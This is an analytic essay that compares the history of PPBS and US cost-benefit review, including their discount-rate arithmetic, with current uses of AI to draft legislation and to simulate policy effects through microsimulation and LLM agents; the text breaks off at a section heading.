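# What past quantified policy analysis predicts for AI-drafted legislation

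## PPBS, cost-benefit review and the arithmetic behind them

Under the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS), United States federal agencies built their budgets around objectives, compared alternative ways to reach them, and planned spending several years ahead. The Department of Defense adopted the system in the early 1960s, and President Lyndon Johnson ordered civilian agencies to use it in 1965. Since 1981, cost-benefit review has required federal agencies to send their major regulations to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), with an estimate of the gains and losses in money, before issuing them. Both systems made quantified analysis central to decisions that officials and politicians had previously settled largely by bargaining.

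Language models can now write the text of a bill or a regulation, and simulation software can estimate its effects on households, firms or the budget. Some of the work of an official who uses these tools would be familiar to a budget analyst of 1966, because somebody still has to state the objective, choose the options, pick the assumptions and give a number to the person who decides. PPBS and cost-benefit review left about sixty years of evidence on how that work tends to turn out. How much of this evidence applies to AI depends on how the two systems worked in practice and on the arithmetic they share.

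### PPBS

The method grew out of work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the Air Force. Economists there treated the choice between weapons as a problem of achieving as much of a military objective as possible within a given budget. Charles Hitch, who had led RAND's economists, became comptroller of the Defense Department under Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's Secretary of Defense from 1961. RAND was still influential when the system spread to civilian agencies. The Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, issued a RAND-sponsored study of the method, Novick's *Program budgeting, program analysis and Federal budget* (1965).

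Jones and McCaffery (2005), in *Reform of the Planning, Programming, Budgeting System, and Management Control*, judge that control and politics had as much to do with the founding of PPBS as rational planning did. They recount that before McNamara, the military services had drawn up their budgets largely independently of one another, and secretaries had tended to defer to generals and admirals. McNamara, who wanted control as well as better analysis, involved senior civilians deeply in budget decisions, extended the planning horizon from one year to five, and required comparisons of cost and effectiveness across the services.

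The Defense version, fully running by 30 June 1964, had the three stages listed in its name. In planning, staff assessed the threats the country faced. In programming, they chose the forces, such as aircraft carriers, tanks and nuclear weapons, that would meet those threats over several years. In budgeting, they worked out what the current year's share of those forces would cost. Hitch's young civilian analysts in the Secretary's office did most of the program analysis.

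Johnson announced the government-wide system to his cabinet on 25 August 1965. In *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads*, Johnson (1965) gave it five aims: to identify national goals precisely, choose the most urgent, search for the cheapest effective means, look at costs beyond the next year, and measure performance. Each agency head was to have a central planning staff that reported directly to the agency head. Johnson also cautioned that "no system, no matter how refined, can make decisions for you", which the system's enthusiasts later tended to forget. In *PPBS comes to Washington*, Held (1966) observed that the procedure Johnson called revolutionary sounded "merely sensible", and thought it might be both.

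In October, Budget Director Charles Schultze sent agency heads the detailed instructions in a Budget Bureau bulletin. He passed it to the director of the CIA in *Letter to Honorable W. F. Raborn, Jr. from Charles L. Schultze* (Schultze, 1965). The CIA was one of 22 departments and agencies that had to comply, and the Bureau encouraged another 17 to follow the same principles.

Agencies began with the program structure, a list of categories that grouped everything an agency did by purpose. The Coast Guard served as an illustration. Congress funded it under headings such as operating expenses, construction, retired pay and reserve training, and its own activity schedule was organized by type of equipment and facility (vessels, aircraft, shore stations). The proposed structure replaced these with search and rescue, aids to navigation, law enforcement, merchant marine safety and a few others.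 With a budget line for vessel operations, a reader has no way to ask whether another million dollars would save more lives through rescue or through better buoys. The new headings make that question almost unavoidable, but whoever draws them up also determines which comparisons are easy to make.

Each agency then prepared a Program and Financial Plan, usually covering five years and updated annually. Schultze wanted accomplishments measured in physical units where possible, such as the number of children in pre-school training or the hours of Spanish-language broadcasts by the Voice of America. Where no adequate measure existed, agencies were to describe the objective as concretely as they could. A yearly Program Memorandum for each category summarised and justified the plan. It had to compare the cost and effectiveness of alternative programs, state the assumptions, and show how far the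 recommendations depended on the uncertain ones. Special studies, or "issue papers", covered individual policy questions, many of them raised by the Budget Bureau.

On a rough annual schedule, bureaus within an agency submitted proposals by March, and the analytic staff finished the memoranda by May. The Budget Bureau reviewed them in a spring "preview". The agency turned the first year of its revised plan into budget estimates by September, and the president made final decisions before January. The first round was much more hurried. Agencies had ten days to name a responsible official, until 1 November 1965 to settle tentative categories, and until 1 May 1966 to deliver the first memoranda.

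Congress went on appropriating money under the old headings, so agencies needed "crosswalks", tables that converted the program categories back into the accounts Congress recognised. In *Looking Back at PPBS* (1977), Havens, who had spent ten years in the Budget Bureau and its successor, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), separated PPBS as an administrative process from PPBS as an analytical idea. The process was the plans, papers and crosswalks. The idea was to compare systematically what programs cost and achieve, and it can survive even if the process fails. After the first year, Johnson complained that too many agencies had been slow to set up the system, and that those which had it often did not use it in their top decisions. The civilian process ended in 1971. The Defense Department kept its own, renamed it in 2003, and by 2005 was using it to commit more than $400 billion a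 year.

### Cost-benefit review

The central test of cost-benefit review is older than PPBS. In the *Flood Control Act of 1936*, the U.S. Congress declared that the federal government should improve rivers for flood control "if the benefits to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the estimated costs, and if the lives and social security of people were otherwise at risk. Under this wording, a dollar of benefit counts the same whether it goes to a landowner or a tenant, upstream or downstream, so the analyst can add the gains into a single total. Congress could apply its own standard loosely. The act's entry for Rutland, Vermont, lists dikes on Otter Creek at a construction cost of $49,500 but gives no figure for benefits. The U.S. Code still contained the 1936 test in August 2026.

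In February 1981, President Ronald Reagan extended the cost-benefit test from public spending, such as flood control, to regulation. A rule that requires filters on chimneys, for example, costs the Treasury very little but chimney owners a great deal. Executive Order 12291 barred agencies from regulating unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs, and it required them to choose the way of reaching an objective that had the least net cost. Earlier presidents had also asked for economic analysis of rules, but according to the Cato Institute's *Harnessing Regulation*, published that year, an agency now had to meet a cost-benefit test before it could propose a rule, except where a statute forbade this. The article also noted that the order did not explain how an agency was to show that benefits outweighed costs when nobody could quantify the effects.

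OIRA, which Congress had created in 1980 to control federal paperwork, became the reviewer. President Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 but kept its core. Under the White House's *Executive Order #12866*, an agency may regulate only after "a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs. "Justify" is looser than "outweigh", and the order also recognises benefits that are hard to quantify and includes distributive impacts and equity in its list of net benefits. Officials can therefore treat two rules with identical totals differently, depending on how much weight they give to what the totals omit.

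A rule subject to the order travels roughly as follows.

1. The agency sends OIRA a list of planned rules and marks those it considers significant. The main criterion is an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year, but a rule also qualifies if it raises novel legal or policy issues or conflicts with another agency's plans. OIRA has ten working days to add rules that the agency left unmarked.
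2. The agency writes the draft and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For the economically largest rules it must also analyse the feasible alternatives.
3. OIRA reviews both documents, normally within 90 days, and circulates them to other parts of government. It can clear the rule, negotiate changes, or return it with written reasons. The president, or the vice president on his behalf, settles disputes that OIRA and the agency cannot.
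4. The agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the public comments, in most cases for at least 60 days.
5. The agency revises the rule in the light of the comments and sends it through OIRA again before publishing the final version.

The public can follow part of this. For example, OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a Department of Homeland Security rule on fees for Optional Practical Training, a work permission for foreign students. The rule is listed as economically significant and at the proposed stage, and OIRA received it on 20 August 2026.

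Clinton's order is still in force, but the practice around it has changed sharply. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), who want the older practice restored, describe the changes in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. An order of January 2025 requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs with savings from the repeals. In October 2025 an OMB memorandum dropped the analysis requirements for many deregulatory rules. It also set presumptive review periods of 14 days for repeals of rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful and 28 days for other repeals. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency issued limits on emissions from gas turbines without assigning a dollar value to the health effects. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reported that the administration's regulatory plan for 2026 covers 702 rules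 and projects $1.5 trillion in cost savings. That figure is only one side of a cost-benefit comparison, because it doesn't include what the public loses when rules are repealed.

### The arithmetic

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's expected gains and losses in money, converts those that fall in the future into present values, and compares the totals. The result is the net present value:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over the years t = 0, 1, 2, … T

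Here Bₜ is the benefit in year t, Cₜ the cost in that year, r the discount rate, and T the last year the analyst counts. A positive total means the measured gains exceed the measured losses. PPBS studies often compared programs by cost per unit of output instead, such as dollars per trainee, which avoids pricing the output. But when costs and results fell in different years, analysts still needed a way to compare one year with another.

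Every B and C in the formula is a difference from a baseline, the assumed future without the policy. Nobody can observe that future once the policy is in place, so the analyst has to construct it. If firms would have installed safer equipment anyway, the lives that equipment saves are not a benefit of the rule, and its price is not a cost of the rule. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, warns against the related error of treating effects as results of an agency's decision when they come from the underlying statute or from firms complying early because they expected the rule.

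The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces future gains and losses to compare them with present ones. At 3%, $100 a year from now is worth about $97 today. OMB's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, directs agencies to use two rates. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that 3% represents the "social rate of time preference", roughly the rate at which people trade consumption now for consumption later, while 7% represents the average pre-tax return on private capital. The better rate depends on whether a rule displaces consumption or investment. If firms pass the cost on to shoppers, people consume less, and the lower rate fits better. If firms cancel investments to pay the cost, the higher rate fits better because society loses what those investments would have earned.

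A November 2023 revision of Circular A-4 set a single default discount rate of 2.0% (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*), but the Trump administration rescinded the revision in January 2025 and restored the 2003 version. OMB also publishes separate discount rates every year for other purposes, chiefly decisions such as whether to lease or buy. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) expressly excludes regulatory analysis from the scope of these rates.

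Analysis of rules that protect health also requires the value of a statistical life, which is the money value of preventing one expected death. Economists infer it from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This is a price for small reductions in risk spread over many people, and it can't be used to decide how much to spend on rescuing a particular person, such as a trapped miner.

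Suppose a rule requires factories to install equipment that costs $1,000 million today and nothing afterwards. The equipment prevents 8 deaths a year for 20 years, beginning a year from now, and the agency values each death prevented at $10 million, so the yearly benefit is $80 million. Without discounting, the benefits total $1,600 million and exceed the cost by $600 million. Discounted at 3%, the last year's $80 million is worth about $44 million today, and at 7% about $21 million. The table gives the totals and shows the effect of changing one other assumption.

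| Deaths prevented per year | Value of each | Discount rate | Present value of benefits | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $10 million | 3% | $1,190 million | +$190 million |
| 8 | $10 million | 7% | $848 million | −$152 million |
| 8 | $10 million | 2% | $1,308 million | +$308 million |
| 6 | $10 million | 3% | $893 million | −$107 million |
| 8 | $8 million | 3% | $952 million | −$48 million |

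The first two rows have the same equipment, factories and deaths, and differ only in the discount rate. That difference is enough to turn a rule society should apparently adopt into one it should reject. The break-even rate is just under 5%, between OMB's two official rates. Changing the baseline also reverses the result, as the fourth row shows. If deaths in these factories were going to fall anyway, so that the rule prevents 6 a year instead of 8, its costs exceed its benefits even at 3%. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell how close it came to having the opposite sign.

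The example's benefits are deliberately close to its costs. A rule whose benefits were ten times its costs would pass under every assumption in the table, so the choice of discount rate would hardly matter. The rate matters more when benefits are long delayed, since a rule that costs money now and prevents deaths only after forty years loses most of its measured benefit even at moderate rates.

Sorting effects into costs and benefits is partly a matter of convention. Robinson proposes counting the resources that go into a rule as costs and its outcomes as benefits, with any offsetting effect in the same column as the effect it offsets. The sorting doesn't change the net figure, provided the signs are right, but it can change the ratio of benefits to costs. A transfer, such as a tax credit, cancels out because the recipient's gain is the Treasury's loss. For that reason, the economist Greg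 Leiserson has called for an end to cost-benefit requirements for tax and transfer rules, in a proposal announced in The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* (2026). In a piece excerpted in Speck's *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (2026), Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant argue that the method sets aside the transfers that such rules exist to make.

### Budgets, bills and regulations

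Neither PPBS nor cost-benefit review was built to review legislation, which matters when comparing them with AI that drafts it. A bill is a proposed statute that becomes law when both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. A regulation, or rule, is an agency's generally applicable statement with the force of law, and the agency can issue it only under authority already granted by statute. The president's budget is a request for money that Congress may grant, change or ignore.

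PPBS governed budgets and affected bills only indirectly. Schultze instructed agencies to include activities under possible new legislation in their multi-year plans, propose new laws in their Program Memoranda, and submit a legislative program each September with their estimates. Cost-benefit review governs agency rules and does not bind Congress. Members of Congress instead receive a score, the official estimate of a bill's effect on the federal budget, from the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in 1974. Havens saw much of PPBS in the act that created the office, including its five-year projections.

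A bill can look good by its score and bad by its net present value, or the reverse. If Congress wrote the invented factory rule into a statute, the score would be close to zero, because private firms would pay the $1,000 million and the deaths prevented would barely affect the budget.

Bills also determine how far cost-benefit review reaches. Clinton's order applies only to the extent permitted by law, and agencies need not choose the option with the highest net benefit where a statute requires something else. A few words in a bill can therefore exempt every later rule under it from the net-benefit test. With AI drafting, the same language model could write or revise the clause in the bill, the regulation that the clause authorises, and the cost-benefit analysis that goes to OIRA with the regulation. In the historical systems, different people in different institutions wrote these texts,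 often years apart.

### From the record to AI

The history of PPBS cannot show what happens when a government hands its decisions to a machine. Havens describes a popular picture of PPBS, much like some present hopes for AI, in which a computer would eventually produce the best distribution of public money and replace human judgment. But by Havens' account, very few of the people who ran PPBS expected this, so the resemblance alone does not support an inference from PPBS to AI.

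Even within one government and one decade, people disputed how widely the lessons of PPBS applied. A text in the U.S. Senate's *Planning-Programming-Budgeting* hearings argued against simply transferring the system from Defense to foreign affairs. Defense planners had long lead times and worked with factors they could, at least in principle, quantify, whereas diplomats had to respond quickly to events and weigh intangibles. Rowen (1970), writing from RAND, made a similar but more general point in *Assessing the Role of Systematic Decision Making in the Public Sector*, that systematic analysis had most to offer where, among other conditions, the president had more power to decide than Congress and the program was not a traditional way of moving income to some group. Legislation often meets neither condition, which is a reason to be cautious about applying findings from budgets and rules to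 bills.

For a past finding to carry over, the new case must therefore share the mechanism behind it, meaning the incentives of the people involved and the means through which they acted. In the invented rule, OMB sets the discount rates, so an agency that badly wants approval must turn to the inputs it controls, such as the baseline or the number of deaths prevented. It has a reason to prefer an estimate of 8 deaths prevented to one of 6, and it can choose between them. Suppose that a ministry uses an AI simulation to support a bill, that its staff can rerun the model with different baselines, and that legislators see only the last run. The incentive and the means are both present, so one should expect the same behaviour, and probably more of it because rerunning the model is so easy. If an independent office sets the baseline and the software records every run, the staff have the same motive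 but much less opportunity, so the old finding gives a weaker prediction, or none.

Other findings depend on conditions that AI may remove. Johnson told his cabinet that PPBS would need "the best you now have and the best you can find", and Schultze gave agencies a little over six months to produce their first memoranda. To the extent that PPBS disappointed because trained analysts were scarce and the paperwork was slow, its failure predicts little about systems that can draft a memorandum in minutes. AI may not remove a shortage of judgment, however. Circular A-4 warned agencies in 2003 that they could not conduct a good analysis "according to a formula", and Robinson, after some forty years in the field, still considers training people who can exercise that judgment the main obstacle. We cannot tell from the records of PPBS and OIRA whether language models supply such judgment or only the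 prose that used to accompany it.

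## How AI systems draft laws and simulate their effects

A language model writes a bill as it writes anything else, by adding one fragment of text at a time based on patterns in a very large body of earlier writing. That writing includes statutes and regulations, and drafters constantly reuse the same phrasing, so a one-line request is enough to get something that looks like a law. Drafting a bill that a legislature can safely pass takes several more steps, each requiring some of the judgment that the budget analysts of the 1960s were so short of.

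### From instruction to revised bill

Suppose an official asks a model to turn the invented rule on factory safety equipment into a bill. The instruction "Require factories to install the equipment" does not specify which factories must comply, by what date, who pays, or what the penalty is. The model will fill these gaps with whatever is usual in similar laws, and the draft will not show which provisions somebody chose and which the model filled in. The official therefore sets the objective and also decides, often without noticing, how much else to leave to the model.

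In the next step, retrieval, a search program finds existing law relevant to the request and adds the passages to the model's input. Without them, the model has only its training, which may be out of date, and it may cite sections that don't exist. Somebody has to choose the collection to search (for example, the federal code alone, or also court rulings and state law) and notice when a relevant statute is missing from the results. A lawyer with twenty years in the field is much better able to notice such a gap than the person who typed the request.

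The model then drafts the operative text, the clauses that will bind people after enactment. Small wording choices can change what a clause does. An agency that "may" inspect factories is free not to, and a definition of "factory" can include or exclude a workshop with four employees. The official has to check that each clause does what the government wants, and finding errors of this kind in fluent text is slow.

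A US regulation comes with a preamble that gives the agency's reasons and, in the final version, its answers to public comments. Many parliaments expect an explanatory memorandum with each bill. A model can write a persuasive preamble for a rule as easily as for its repeal, so the government still has to say which reasons it acted on.

An analyst can simulate the effects of a draft law. People choose the baseline, the data and the outcomes to report, as they do in any cost-benefit analysis. Then someone revises the text in response to the results or to public comments, and runs the simulation again. Software can keep proposing amendments indefinitely, but a person has to decide which results count as a problem and when the bill is finished.

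How real these decisions are depends a good deal on office routine. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, described a federal deregulation tool called SweetREX that could pick regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule, with human approval at the agency's discretion. Staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development had to justify in writing any disagreement with the tool's recommendations, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, so rejecting a recommendation took more work than accepting it.

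### Drafting in practice

A very short version of this process produced a law in Brazil in 2023. Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged and did not tell his 35 colleagues where it came from. The council passed it unanimously in October, and he disclosed its origin only after it had taken effect in November. The case shows that a chatbot of that period could write a short local law that a council would accept. It is weak evidence about harder drafting tasks, because the subject was narrow, the measure was popular, and Rosário had already decided what it should do.

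The US Department of Transportation has a far more ambitious plan, which ProPublica described in January 2026 from department records and interviews with six employees. In December 2025, more than 100 staff, including division heads and senior lawyers, attended a demonstration of the department's version of Gemini, Google's language model. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords, and got back what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency sets out a planned rule. One employee thought it lacked the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

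Without the missing text, it is hard to know what the 80% to 90% refers to. Preambles are often much longer than the rules they explain, and the presenter reportedly called most of what goes into them "word salad". Software that wrote only the preamble might therefore produce nine-tenths of the pages without writing any binding rules. If the figure refers to effort instead, the demonstration did little to support it, because writing the clauses that bind airlines and pipeline operators takes expertise in the subject and in existing statutes and case law.

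In January the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues at a meeting that getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to a complete draft, ready for OIRA, in 30 days. OIRA normally has 90 days to review such a draft. According to notes of the meeting, Zerzan said "We want good enough", not a perfect rule or even a very good one, and added that the department was "flooding the zone".

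The presenter was not very worried about hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, because staff would catch them. One employee concluded that rule writers would become proofreaders. But by then the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of Trump's second term, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to proofread. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Zerzan had called the department the "point of the spear" of federal AI use. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one thought it was mostly marketing.

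An employee briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the U.S. Department of Transportation had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished. The department's later *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, part of its strategy for 2026 and 2027, mentions "AI-assisted rulemaking" as a general aim and proposes using AI to search existing regulations for outdated rules. But the specific rulemaking tool it describes sorts and summarises public comments. In August 2026 the department was using AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a digest of a Bloomberg report. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar tool that judged whether each commenter supported or opposed a rule. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities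 and Federal Rulemaking*, a 2026 article in a Harvard law journal, mentions a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents.

An internal AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a qualified employee to review and validate AI results used for a "final DOT action document". The policy's header is dated 26 August, but its effective date is given only as July, with the day left blank. A proposed rule is not ordinarily a final action in legal usage, so the requirement may not cover a document like the one Gemini produced at the demonstration. The policy also has the department destroy prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff have moved them into an official recordkeeping system, so any prompts not filed as records would be gone well before the usual 60-day comment period ended. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage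 in Agency Rulemaking*, recommends that commenters ask agencies for these prompts and outputs, and for the checks that staff performed on them.

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, and the government said it expected AI to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The planned system would link federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. It would also track how laws affect the population and the economy, and regularly suggest amendments. The plan would thus combine retrieval, drafting, measurement of effects and revision.

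The announcement is good evidence of what the Emirati government wants, but it does not establish that any law in force began as the system's draft. The 70% figure was only an expectation. Testing it would require the usual time from instruction to enactment before and after the office was created, and some record of how much the government's lawyers changed the drafts, because time spent on revision could offset most of the time saved in drafting.

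New Zealand's trial was smaller and easier to interpret. In 2025 the Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested a proof of concept in which AI wrote first drafts of the clause-by-clause explanatory notes that accompany bills. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the office tied the test to concerns about over-reliance and control of its data. Lawyers write the bill before the model describes it, so a reader can check every sentence of the note against the clause it explains. A wrong note can still mislead legislators, many of whom will read the note more closely than the bill. The test was only a proof of concept, so it is not evidence that the office has adopted the tool.

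Most of the other uses that Stokel-Walker describes also support drafting without replacing it. The Italian Senate clusters similar amendments so that staff can compare them faster, and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses AI to classify legislative material. British officials used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses on water reform into themes. The government said this cost £240 and took about two hours of processing, followed by 22 hours of expert checks. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI error finder that flagged a flaw that let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. The prime minister then suggested that parliament use AI to check its bills. The Estonian case counts in the technology's favour because officials had missed the flaw.

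### Can a model supply the reasons?

Explanatory documents look like the safest part of the process to automate. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) tested how well language models write them, using 15 Romanian legislative proposals on labour law, criminal law and administrative procedure. Six models received a structured description of each proposal, including its amendments article by article, but not its official memorandum of reasons. The prompt told each model to act as a Romanian legislative expert and write the most likely memorandum. Each model did this five times per proposal, producing 450 outputs in total. Another language model then compared each output with the official memorandum and scored it from 1 to 5.

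| Model | Overall closeness | Agreement on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The scores are probably too generous. The judging model never gave less than 3, and it tended to prefer longer answers, which the three leading models wrote. The gap between closeness and factual agreement is more informative. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap. It found the right kinds of argument but sometimes supported them with wrong dates or invented article numbers and institutional references. A busy legislator would probably recognise the structure and miss the errors.

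The models did best on procedural amendments and on proposals that implemented European Union directives, with an average closeness of 4.53. They did worst on politically unusual proposals. One to earmark money for a particular religious institution scored 3.93, because the models gave plausible general reasons instead of the sponsors' own. Models available in late 2026 are considerably stronger than these six and would presumably invent fewer article numbers. Greater ability helps less with the earmark, because the sponsors' reasons aren't in the bill, and a model can't report them unless a person supplies them or the model can find them by searching.

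The test is also limited because an official memorandum gives the reasons that sponsors chose to publish, which may not be the ones that motivated them. A model that matched the memorandum perfectly would have learned to write the official justification, which is useful to a ministry but less useful to a legislator who wants to know why the bill exists.

### Microsimulation

Governments simulated the effects of laws long before language models existed, and the usual method for taxes and benefits is microsimulation. An analyst writes the rules of a law as computer code and applies them to each household in a data sample. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre maintains one such model, EUROMOD, which covers the tax and benefit systems of all 27 EU member states. It runs mainly on household survey data, and outside researchers can use it.

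Suppose a bill creates a child benefit of €1,200 a year per child, reduced by 10% of household income above €20,000. A surveyed household has two children and an income of €30,000. The code starts with €2,400, subtracts 10% of €10,000, and returns €1,400. If this household stands for 1,500 similar ones in the population, it adds €2.1 million to the cost of the bill. The whole cost is

Cost = Σ wᵢ (Bᵢ,new − Bᵢ,old), summed over all households i in the sample

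where Bᵢ,new is what household i receives under the bill, Bᵢ,old is what it receives under the baseline, and wᵢ is the number of real households it represents. Because the program calculates each household separately, it can also show how many large families lose money, or what happens to the poorest tenth. If a minister asks for a reduction of 15% instead of 10%, the analyst changes one number, and the same household now gets €900.

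Anyone with the code and data can repeat the calculation and get the same answer, which is a great advantage of the method. Its main weakness is that the basic version ignores how people respond to the law. Some parents will work fewer hours once extra income reduces their benefit, and some who qualify will never apply. Analysts can add estimates of these responses, but the estimates come from outside the law and may be wrong. People also have to interpret the bill before they can code it, for example by deciding whether a grandparent's pension counts as household income.

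A language model could translate a bill into code for the simulation, which would let a drafting office test every version on the day it was written. A mistake in the translation would affect the results for thousands of simulated households at once, but an official could find it by working out a few families' benefits by hand and comparing them with the simulation's results.

### Simulations with language-model agents

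In an LLM agent simulation, the analyst replaces the coded rule with a language model prompted to act as a particular person or organisation. A prompt might describe a parent with two children and an income of €30,000 a year, explain the new benefit, and ask what this parent will do. Other agents can play companies, legislators or lobbyists and exchange messages. The simulation can therefore include responses that basic microsimulation leaves out, such as whether employers will fight the bill or whether parliament will pass it. But when a simulated parent gives up work, the analyst can't find the reason by inspecting a line of code, and the model's answers may sound convincing but have little to do with how people behave.

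For that reason, comparison with real outcomes matters more here than in microsimulation, but researchers have often left it out. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 35 studies of such agents, 15 of which checked only whether the behaviour seemed plausible. For a stricter test, they collected 1,260 policies on AI, including bills, regulations and national strategies, and 711 published expert analyses. They gave a model each policy's provisions, earlier events, and profiles of the organisations concerned, drawn from sources such as votes and lobbying disclosures. The model then had to predict whether the policy would pass, which groups it would affect, and whether each group would gain or lose.

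The researchers could use official records to determine which bills passed. Their test set had 99 bills, of which 38 passed. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a method identifies correctly. Guessing scores about 0.5.

| Basis of the prediction | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether the bill was a US federal one | 0.86 |
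| Text of the bill | 0.80 |
| Text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Several agents' predictions combined | 0.96 |

A model given the bill's text did worse than a rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress. Adding earlier events made the model slightly better than the rule, though 64% of the bills had no recorded events to add. The high 0.96 result comes from models trained after 64% of the test bills, so their training data may have included those bills' outcomes. The inputs may also have contained information from after a bill's date. When the researchers checked the earlier events for 50 policies, 229 of the events they kept cited analyses published after the date of the bill.

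There was no official record of gains and losses to compare with. Instead, another language model read the expert analyses and extracted which of 34 types of stakeholder, such as chipmakers and AI laboratories, the experts thought would benefit or suffer. The scores therefore measure agreement with the model's summary of expert opinion, not with the actual effects on stakeholders.

On that measure, using a separate agent for each stakeholder, which makes these simulations look realistic, scored 0.07 to 0.12 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than using one prompt to cover all the stakeholders together. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own changed the score by at most 0.02. Debates lasting 20 rounds brought no improvement, mainly because the agents hardly ever changed their answers. A small model trained on past cases, however, beat much larger models without that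 training by at least 0.17 in predicting who would gain or lose across broad stakeholder categories. The larger models in these tests, such as GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, were well behind the best of 2026, so the absolute scores probably understate what is now possible. It is less clear that newer models would reverse the ranking of methods.

Le and colleagues also examined why agents agree to proposals. They took 121 proposals that an agent had accepted from a partner and reran each decision under different conditions. The agents took the proposed action in 5.8% of cases without any proposal, 35.5% with the partner's full persuasive pitch, and 40.5% when the researchers only listed the action among the available options. The partner's arguments therefore seem to have added nothing. An analyst who uses such agents to test whether industry would accept a compromise could get a yes largely because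 the compromise was listed as an option.

*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates both an economy and elections. The economic simulation first gave each voter agent an income, taxes and benefits. The agents also had a religion, a locality and a habitual party, and they chose between anonymised parties under the electoral rules of seven real countries. When the results were compared with actual elections, the best of the four models, gpt-oss-20b, had correctly identified the party with the most seats in only two countries, Germany and Japan. It chose the wrong party in the United States, where there were only two options. It ranked the parties reasonably well in four countries, with a rank correlation above 0.6, where 1 means an identical order. But the voters' prompts included the previous election's results, so repeating the old ranking might have done about as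 well.

The second half of the simulation followed 100 bills through parliament. A committee of nine could reject, shrink or expand each bill, a government bureau negotiated its budget, and interest groups sent messages and offered campaign money. The chamber then debated and voted. The bills were fictional, so the results can't be checked against real votes, but they varied widely between models. The simulated parliament enacted 52% of the bills with Gemma-4-12B and 90% with Llama-3.1-8B. Party discipline raised the share enacted by 20 percentage points with Gemma and lowered it by 12 with Qwen3-14B, so a ministry testing whether stricter discipline would help its legislation would get opposite results depending on which of those two models it used. These are small models, and results from larger ones may agree more, but agreement would not make them accurate about real parliaments.

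Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, use simulation to search for policies instead of predicting their fate. For one harm, political manipulation by AI, members of the public had suggested 31 possible measures, which can be combined in just over two billion ways. The researchers' program tries out many combinations and scores each one:

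F = αM − βC + γD

M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost and D is public support. To estimate M, the researchers have a language model rewrite short stories about the harm as if the chosen measures were in force. A model fitted to ordinary people's ratings then scores how severe and widespread the harm seems in the original and rewritten stories. The researchers state that this is perceived harm, not actual harm. They estimated C themselves on a simple scale and based D on ratings of the measures by members of the public.

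People set the weights α, β and γ, and the results depend heavily on them. With equal weights, the search selected only a few measures, all popular and cheap. When the researchers gave priority to reducing harm, it selected many more, although the candidate measures, stories and ratings were the same.

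## How analysis moved power over the agenda

A researcher who sets the weights in such a search largely determines which measures it produces, and so which ones a legislator is likely to hear about. This is a form of agenda power, the ability to decide which options other people consider, in what form and in what order. Someone without a vote can have a lot of it. PPBS and cost-benefit review both gave agenda power to officials who had little before, and a simple model of voting explains much of how this happened.

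### The setter model

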